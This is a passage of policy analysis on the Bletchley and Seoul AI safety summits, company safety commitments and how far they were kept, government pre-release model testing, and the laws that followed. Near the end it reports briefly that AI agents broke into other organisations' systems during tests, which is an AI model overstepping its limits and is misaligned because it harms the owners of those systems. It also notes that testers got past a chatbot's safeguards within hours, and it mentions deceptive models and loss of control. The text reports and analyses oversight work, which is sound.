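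The second day was much more exclusive. The UK government's programme, published on 16 October, said Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while Donelan met the other ministers in parallel. He led two sessions, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the first, governments and international bodies discussed priorities for the next five years. Company leaders, academics and civil society joined the second, which covered the plan for governments to test models before release.

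The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants in the testing talks, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The countries did not include India or any African or Latin American country. China did not attend the second day, which Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* described as a meeting of countries that Britain considered to have "shared values". Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's executive director, was one of three civil society representatives present, according to her institute's *Global Leaders Commit to Pre-Deployment AI Safety Testing*.

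In the session where the companies made their main promises, they therefore had about as many places as the governments, and civil society had hardly any. The governments had a practical reason for this arrangement, since they wanted access to models that only these companies had. But it also gave the companies a hearing with national leaders that most countries at Bletchley did not get.

### The open letter and the official answer

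On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 48 British unions, coordinated it with Connected by Data, a campaign for public influence over data and AI, and Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. The signatories included American, European and international union federations, Amnesty International and Liberty. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* (2023) also lists members of the House of Lords as signatories.

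The letter's signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that paid too much attention to speculative risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They said it neglected problems such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and big technology companies squeezing out small businesses and artists. Their main demand, quoted in Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, was that the communities most exposed to AI harms should have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". The letter asked for a change in who took part and what they discussed, while critics inside the summit set out what new laws should contain.

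The letter called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited" rather than saying it was excluded, and two of the signatories, AI Now and Mozilla, were on the guest list. Kate Bell of the TUC went further, saying that it shouldn't be just "tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI. Nearly two-fifths of the organisations on the list were neither companies nor governments, but she was right that unions had no seat.

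The closest thing to an official reply was a summary of pre-summit engagement that the UK government updated the day after the letter came out. In it, the government defended the process as inclusive and cited 24 events, most of them attended by ministers. Its partners were techUK, the three academic bodies that held events in October, the British Standards Institution, and the Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs. Officials also held roundtables for chief executives and senior business leaders, for venture capital firms, and for think tanks. The government acknowledged that places at the summit were limited, and said the events had given other people a chance to be heard.

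Participants at these events broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda, according to the same record, but they also raised deepfakes, bias, job losses and autonomous weapons. Some warned that complicated rules could lead to regulatory capture by large technology companies. In reply to the wider concerns, the government said its new AI Safety Institute would study social harms such as bias and disinformation as well as cyber and biological risks.

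That was a promise about later work and did not address the complaint about seats. The events also came too late to change the scope, although the views collected there could still affect what people said at Bletchley.

### What the public could find out

In mid-October, The Citizens asked the technology department for the guest list. The department replied that it was "entirely normal for summits of this nature" not to confirm attendees so far in advance. Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* complained that the public had only a bare programme and no way to judge the technology industry's role in the event. In the same article, Abigail Burke of Open Rights Group argued that the companies had a vested interest in pushing the discussion towards a theoretical future.

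Some of these complaints were wrong or soon out of date. The government's list was public by 31 October, the day before the summit. Byline Times also wrote that the government had not explained its focus on biological and cyber risks, but the official introduction had given reasons. It expected the organisers to exclude civil society from the second day, but they admitted three representatives.

However, the list of participants came out on the eve of the summit, too late to be much help to groups that wanted to challenge the selection. It names only organisations, so readers can't tell whether a company sent its chief executive or a lobbyist. The summaries of the roundtables don't attribute views to participants, so the published record would not show whether a company had argued against a legal requirement.

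The official record has a larger gap for the months before the summit. In its engagement summary, the government said that it had "engaged extensively with frontier AI companies", but it gave no dates, names or subjects for those conversations. It gave more detail about its public events, where companies had less opportunity to influence the agenda, than about its private talks with developers. Such confidentiality is common in diplomacy and may have helped companies to speak frankly about their models. It also means that readers cannot tell from the official papers whether the companies steered the agenda.

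### The fringe and its backers

Much of what critics wanted on the agenda was discussed elsewhere in London that week. The AI Fringe, a series of public events from 30 October to 3 November, covered democracy, bias, the future of work and access to justice. The law firm Clifford Chance says in *The UK AI Safety Summit and Fringe* (2023) that it helped organise the series with Google DeepMind, Faculty, the Alan Turing Institute, the Partnership on AI and the communications consultancy Milltown Partners. Faculty, the British AI firm in which both Hogarth and Clifford held shares at some point, describes itself in *The first AI Fringe* as a founding partner.

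The organisers' report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023*, lists 24 partners. They include Accenture, Barclays, the software company Workday and techUK, but also the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and the Institute for the Future of Work. The report does not break down who paid what, so industry's share of the week's funding is unknown. Its editors were Faculty, Milltown Partners, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data and the academic network Responsible AI UK.

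Connected by Data both coordinated the letter against the summit and took part in a fringe that Google DeepMind had helped set up. It also ran a People's Panel there, in which 12 randomly selected members of the public followed the main events and wrote recommendations. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (2023) lists Mozilla and several research centres among its supporters. The panel asked for a system of governance "that places citizens at the heart of decision making".

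DeepMind helped to organise the fringe, a week of events about bias and jobs, which suggests that it was not trying to keep these subjects out of public debate. But a company risks little when they are discussed where no government will decide anything.

Civil society held its own event, the AI and Society Forum, at the Wellcome Collection on 31 October. Its host, Rachel Coldicutt of the consultancy Careful Trouble, said 150 people attended. The letter's three coordinators all spoke.

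### Present harms in the room and in the text

On the summit's opening day, a roundtable chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford discussed crime, elections and inequality, and concluded that existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group also wanted clarity on how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI. The Citizens' *Nov 1 AI Summit Statement* (2023) was therefore wrong about the discussions when it said, as the summit opened, that today's risks were clearly not on the prime minister's agenda.

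Other sessions touched on similar matters. The scientists' roundtable warned against the kind of concentrated power that had developed on the internet. On the second day, ministers in a session chaired by Donelan discussed deepfakes and disinformation ahead of the next year's elections and agreed that these risks were already materialising, according to the summaries for 2 November (*AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). The chair's closing summary for the UK government reported that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks.

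Governments agreed on much less in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The table compares the two.

| Subject | Discussed at the summit, according to the official summaries | In the Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | Yes, in roundtables of their own | Yes, with an agenda for further work |
| Disinformation and elections | Yes, on both days | Disinformation named as a risk that frontier AI may amplify; elections not mentioned |
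| Bias and discrimination | Yes | "Bias mitigation" and fairness in a list of issues to address |
| Market concentration | Yes | No |
| Dismissal by algorithm, predictive policing, biometric surveillance | No | Only a general reference to risks in areas such as employment and justice |
| A pause, or proof of safety before release | Yes, as possibilities | No |

The Bletchley Declaration called human rights, fairness, privacy and bias mitigation "critically important" and said they needed urgent attention. It welcomed the work of existing bodies on these issues but added no new programme. Its two-part agenda of shared scientific understanding and risk-based national policies applies to frontier AI, as does the research network that the signatories promised to support. The declaration therefore kept to the division of labour that Britain had proposed in September.

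At the summit, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. The programme addressed unequal access to AI's benefits but not the harms listed in the open letter.

The declaration differs from the discussions partly because the government announced it as the summit opened, before the roundtables had reached any conclusions. Nothing that Schaake's group or the companies said that day could have changed it. Any industry influence on the text must have come earlier, during the weeks when governments were drafting it.

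The declaration's wording suggests the host's influence. It asks countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and the British government had used "pro-innovation" in the title of its March white paper. Companies presumably liked the phrase, but Britain had adopted it as policy well before the summit.

The last row of the table makes it harder to conclude that companies got what they wanted. Participants in the session on loss of control thought that greater restrictions, or even a pause in some frontier development, might be suitable. Others suggested presuming certain models dangerous until proven safe, which would have been a far greater burden on the leading developers than most rules on bias. The chair's summary lists the presumption of danger as a topic for later summits, but the possible pause appears only in the roundtable notes. The agreed declaration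 contains neither, so it left out ambitious measures on catastrophic risks as well as firm measures on present harms.

### Capture or a useful start?

Kak told TIME that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and that the summit in many ways reflected it. She feared that if industry set the tone, new regulation would entrench the dominant companies. In the same interview, she welcomed what she saw as a late widening of the agenda to include nearer-term risks. The official programme of 16 October already included elections, bias and inequality, so the open letter came too late to have caused the change, though earlier criticism may have helped.

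On the second day, Amba Kak, executive director of AI Now, told the leaders and executives that people at the summit treated ever larger models as inevitable (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). She argued that larger models need more chips, cloud computing and data, which a few companies control, so accepting this path strengthens those companies whatever safety rules come with it. She pointed to Nvidia in chips and to Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing. She also described herself as one of "woefully few" civil society voices in the room.

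This is a better argument than the claim that talk of extinction was a distraction, because it does not depend on the companies being insincere. It also fits the record, since participants discussed market concentration but governments left it out of the declaration. But the omission alone does not show that companies caused it. Several of the governments present wanted AI companies of their own, and national authorities already handled competition policy.

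Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and was much more positive. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that the realistic alternative to Bletchley was no meeting at all. He wrote that governments had failed to hold such a conversation early in the internet's development and were still dealing with the resulting security problems. He thought Britain had done reasonably well at working with the companies without being captured by them, though he listed capture among the main challenges ahead.

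Martin saw three camps at Bletchley: people preoccupied with existential risk, optimists, and a middle group, including himself, who saw AI's dangers as separate, manageable problems. Meta argued the optimists' case "in force" through its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, so at least one of the industry's largest companies was not encouraging fear of extinction. Yet Martin shared the critics' worry about misplaced effort. He wrote that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while paying too little attention to the ordinary software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption.

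In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill (2023) of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, judged the summit against Sunak's aims, which he called narrow. He considered the testing agreement, the new institute, the scientific report and the promise of further summits to be near the upper end of what anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. His verdict is compatible with much of Kak's criticism, since the summit could have achieved its aims even if they were the wrong ones.

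On the second day, Sunak publicly interviewed Elon Musk, who had recently founded xAI, one of the ten companies in the testing talks. Musk's own platform, X, carried the conversation. Martin called the decision to hold it "silly". Gill found Sunak oddly deferential because he didn't challenge Musk's claims that work would become optional and that AI would replace human friendship, and because he sought Musk's approval for inviting China. The conversation dealt more with popular culture than with policy, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. The Citizens thought Sunak should have questioned Musk about racism and disinformation on X instead of treating him as an equal.

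The interview could not have influenced the declaration, which was already a day old. It is evidence of how much the prime minister valued technology executives' approval, as is the reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters on the eve of the summit, where Donelan told industry guests that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. Sunak and Donelan wanted these companies to invest in Britain and submit their models for testing, but had no law to compel them to do either.

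## Seoul, 2024, and the companies' voluntary promises

On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries, the EU and ten companies promised to work together on testing the next generation of AI models. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

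Sunak announced that governments and companies would test new models together before release, but the participants had agreed to something looser. Their statement, which the UK government published the same day, made developers responsible for designing and running safety tests and for dealing with any weaknesses. Governments took responsibility for the overall rules in their own countries and recognised an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluated frontier models before and after release. No company promised to hand over a particular model, and the statement set no deadline or penalty.

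The governments' role covered models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies were American and Mistral was French, which left Britain with Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The participants added that other governments could still protect their citizens from models used in their countries, but Britain had no clear role in overseeing American models.

### What Britain was able to test

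In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test a model before release, while OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model open to the public, without giving the institute time to examine it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

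The institute, usually known as AISI, gave a more positive account in May 2024, writing that it had tested a frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts could be true if that model was Google DeepMind's. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published the same month, argued that AISI's approach did not give adequate assurance that AI systems were safe, and that fixing this would require, among other things, more attention to the contexts in which people use them.

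Access then improved. In November 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had carried out before its release. By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, some only after release, according to a written answer to Parliament from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

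In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. Three months later, Narayan said AISI was receiving the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He did not mention the other companies in the Bletchley talks, such as Meta and xAI.

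The public cannot easily check who has kept the promise. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

The tests have been useful. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has examined, and its staff got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They report these problems to the companies, which try to fix them. This supports the argument that governments needed the developers' cooperation, at least in the absence of a law. But AISI can't order a company to do anything, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their best models.

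The arrangement broke down temporarily in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it, although American bodies had access. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, the Trump administration asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

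On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, though the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said this followed weeks of talks with the American government and the companies, according to the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he also admitted a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

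The gaps of 2024 came from the companies, but the later request came from Washington, so it is poor evidence of industry influence. Together, the gaps and the request show how little the Bletchley statement secured, since Britain can test an American model only if the company is willing and the American government doesn't object. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that by May 2026 the United States' own testing centre had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

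### A shorter guest list in Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit together in May 2024. Most meetings took place online, and the hosts added innovation and inclusivity as themes alongside safety, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. On the first day, leaders from the same group as in the Bletchley testing talks, ten countries plus the EU, agreed the Seoul Declaration.

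The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* promised that "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society would attend. The table compares the organisations on the two official participant lists.

| Category | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27 (23%) | 20 (40%) |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 (33%) | 18 (36%) |
| Academia and civil society | 46 (38%) | 9 (18%) |
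| Multilateral organisations | 7 (6%) | 3 (6%) |
| Total | 120 | 50 |

At Bletchley, academic and civil society organisations slightly outnumbered companies, but in Seoul companies and industry bodies outnumbered them two to one. The two sets of figures are not fully comparable, because the Bletchley figures leave out the British government while the Seoul figures include both hosts. The Seoul list is also probably incomplete, since it has 20 governments and 27 countries backed the ministers' statement. These differences are too small to explain the change.

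The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Mozilla had been guests at Bletchley but were absent this time, and there was still no trade union. The Ada Lovelace Institute attended, as did Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public testing of AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks. Four of the nine organisations were Chinese or Korean, so this part of the list was less Anglo-American than Bletchley's.

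Fourteen of the 18 industry participants signed the safety promises that the hosts announced on the first day. The four that did not were LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Tencent and the Frontier Model Forum. The hosts therefore seem to have invited companies mainly to make commitments. That would explain industry's share of the places even if no company lobbied for them, but it also meant that few independent critics were present when the companies made their promises.

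At a second event, Korean companies and foreign AI firms announced a separate Seoul business pledge on responsible AI development, according to Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. The safety promises were more specific than this pledge and have had more influence on later law.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu is Chinese. The Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax and the American companies Magic and Nvidia joined later. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that officials last added names on 7 February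 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before that summit. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which model capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The signatories agreed to follow eight clauses. The table summarises these from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the commitments in a database of AI policy documents.

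| Clause | What each company promised | Discretion it kept |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | It assesses risks before and during training, and considers outside evaluations, only "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain them, and monitor how close its models come | It sets the thresholds itself, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
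| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | No minimum standard |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model | It judges for itself how much risk remains |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | No set amount |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Internal oversight is enough |
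| VII | To be open about how it carries out these promises, and to share more with trusted bodies such as its home government | It can withhold details that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders help to assess its models and its framework | Outsiders need not take part |

Clause IV is the strongest. It bars a company from releasing a model, or continuing to develop it, if the company cannot bring the model's risks below the threshold. Participants at Bletchley had discussed pauses and proof of safety before release, but governments put neither in their declaration. Six months later, companies accepted something in that direction. But the duty applies only if the company has set a clear threshold and admits that its model exceeds it.

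The signatories also kept the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. This was reasonable in 2024, when nobody knew how to measure many of these risks, but it also let a company weaken its framework later and still argue that it was keeping its promises.

Governments were supposed to set some of the missing thresholds. In Seoul, ministers agreed to develop shared ones for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government. Shared thresholds would have limited each company's freedom to choose its own.

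The British and Korean governments announced the commitments without saying who drafted them. AGORA's editors classify the document as a private company's proposal, but that may only mean that companies made the promises. The document defines frontier AI almost exactly as the British government did in 2023, so British officials probably helped draft it.

The main idea predated the summit and came from outside government. AI companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, did much to popularise them. By September 2024 four companies had frameworks, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), and three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed in Seoul.

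In Seoul, governments therefore asked other developers to follow a practice that a few leading ones had adopted voluntarily. This fits Wei and colleagues' account of how companies set the agenda through early safety policies. It was not obviously bad for the public, because the other companies had no published plan, but it meant the discussion began with how companies should govern themselves.

### How many signatories kept their word

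Soon after the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 companies that had published frameworks, although xAI's was only a draft. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one.

| Position at the end of 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published by the time of the Paris summit or soon after | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (final version later) |
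| Framework published later | Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Counting IBM and Samsung, eight of the 20 companies had not done what they promised. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither company appears to have been penalized.

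The deadline probably had an effect. More than half of the 12 companies announced their frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and several appeared around the time of the Paris summit. Few of these companies were under legal pressure to publish by then. The report also mentions research that found uneven compliance with earlier voluntary promises. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it.

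Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to check, but it is little indication of what the framework contains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

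The researchers acknowledged that aviation is a demanding comparison for such a young field. They therefore added up the best score any company had achieved on each criterion, and found that a company copying all these practices would reach 54%. On that evidence, most companies could have promised far more by adopting practices that other companies already used.

The frameworks, like the Seoul clauses, were vaguely worded. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to important steps like pausing development, and often could not tell who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was the purpose of clause II. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

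The Midas Project, an American watchdog, was also disappointed, and rated each company in a tracker in February 2025. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks, including biological weapons and deceptive models. The watchdog's director, Tyler Johnston, still called the Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward".

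By mid-2026 there was concern that companies were going backwards on safety. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on a range of safety practices. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

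With that condition, the companies have gone back on the most valuable promise they made in Seoul. The argument for the condition is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. But the companies knew this in May 2024, and clause IV contains no exception for competition. Still, they can point to their right to revise their approach and explain why, so it is hard to accuse them of a clear breach.

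The index has its own slant. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, and argued that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. That is a fair objection to the grade, but it does not explain why Mistral did not publish a framework after signing a promise to do so.

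What companies do in practice is less certain. The institute recorded Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as mostly implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. For Anthropic, at least, it based the assessment on the company's own survey answers.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It said that the model beat rivals by "meaningful margins". Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the Biden White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art.

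Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". She said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, a document describing a model and its testing, at the full launch. But according to TIME, Google had made the model available to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, a few days earlier.

The model card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a short section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with specific results. Google reported "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, though not to a level it considered dangerous, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

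On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on digital rights. The signatories called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers.

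Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks", including by AISI. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers. But the company, which had been the first to give AISI early access, told TIME that it had given AISI this model only after the release.

The commitments only partly support the accusation. The signatories promised to report publicly on what their models can and can't do, but set no date. Clause I required Google to assess risks before deployment, and Google maintained that it had. So the delay alone was not clearly a breach of the Seoul text, though it is hard to reconcile with the White House pledge. The parliamentarians had a stronger case about the testers, because clause VIII required Google to explain how outsiders were involved, and for five months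 it had not even confirmed whether AISI was among them.

Calling the model "experimental" was Google's weakest argument. A promise about what happens before deployment means very little if a company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people and claim not to have deployed it. The signatories in Seoul had defined frontier AI but not deployment, and Google benefited from the omission.

Other companies had also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after the tool came out, and issued none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". At the time of the letter, xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, which had been out for at least a month. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, said the group had chosen Google because DeepMind was based in London. Google did give AISI its next major model, Gemini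 3, before release, though we can't tell whether the letter influenced that.

### Did the promises lead to law?

People who see the summits as useful groundwork can point to laws that now require what the companies promised in Seoul. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. New York has passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315.

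These rules go further in some respects than the Seoul commitments, in which the companies promised only to be suitably transparent. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The summit's share of the credit is less clear. The EU had settled the main terms of the AI Act before the companies signed, so Seoul could have influenced only the details that officials filled in later. American legislators could also have borrowed the idea of frameworks directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. But Seoul spread the practice from three of the signatories to most of them, and a law is easier to pass when most of the big companies already do what it requires. Velasco and colleagues also traced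 parts of the EU code to summit commitments.

Laws seem to have done more than the voluntary promises to improve the companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some companies have also been more willing to make promises than to tie them to a law. Meta signed in Seoul but declined to sign the EU code, and xAI accepted only the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta may have had reasons other than safety, since the code also covers other subjects, including copyright. Mistral signed the code, and so agreed to give EU officials the kind of document it has not published.

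If a state fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, they have a reason to promise little in them. Stelling and colleagues noted that it was still legally unclear what would count as a violation in California, and the discretionary language they found would make a violation hard to prove. Nobody has shown that companies weakened their pause pledges for this reason. Still, lawmakers who base a law on company frameworks should set minimum standards for them, because otherwise the regulated companies will decide how strict the law is.

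### Or did they take its place?

Britain provides the best evidence for the opposite view, that voluntary promises displaced binding rules. During the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, given that three of four developers had reportedly not provided the early access agreed at Bletchley. The department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called them "a historic first".

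Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in the next government, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025 ministers had reportedly delayed legislation to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. When an MP asked in October 2025 about making pre-release tests compulsory, Narayan replied that AISI already tested models in voluntary collaboration with developers. In 2026 he still defended the voluntary system but would not rule out a law.

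Ministers used the companies' cooperation to answer calls for legislation, but they might not have legislated without it. The previous government had ruled out early legislation before it had any such promises, and the later delay had more to do with Washington. The promises made it easier to put off a law that ministers were already reluctant to pass. They may have been more reluctant because the government could test models only with the developers' consent, which gave it a reason not to annoy them.

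The American government has shown that a state can restrict an AI model without the developer's consent. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend it under export-control rules. This power did not come from a summit agreement, and using it did not require a safety framework. But it is crude, and the United States used it for its own security, without giving the other governments at Bletchley and Seoul a say.

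Some in the industry now want to repeat this sequence, with promises first and possibly rules later. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded testing body with a mostly independent board and government oversight. Developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, and approval could eventually become a condition of selling them, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Governance* (2026). The proposal goes well beyond Seoul, because outsiders would test the models and might eventually be able to block a release. But the arrangement could also stay voluntary for years, as AISI's access has.

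Pressure for a British law grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In September the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government planned to use a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that there was still "no obligation on AI developers", and that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

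In November the Commons committee responsible for business and science called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. It wanted a regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to require independent checks of companies' safety claims and to delay or forbid a release. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses the committee found in British safeguards. One was the lack of any legal power to access models, three years after the testing talks at Bletchley. Another was the lack of defined thresholds for unacceptable risk, though ministers had agreed in Seoul to develop them together. The MPs had heard that companies still applied different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether their models met them.

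## Paris, 2025: investment, national champions and the retreat from safety

None of the companies that had published safety frameworks, as they promised in Seoul, presented one at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Instead, they showed new products and talked about innovation. That suited the hosts, for whom "action" mainly meant the adoption of AI.

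### Who ran the summit

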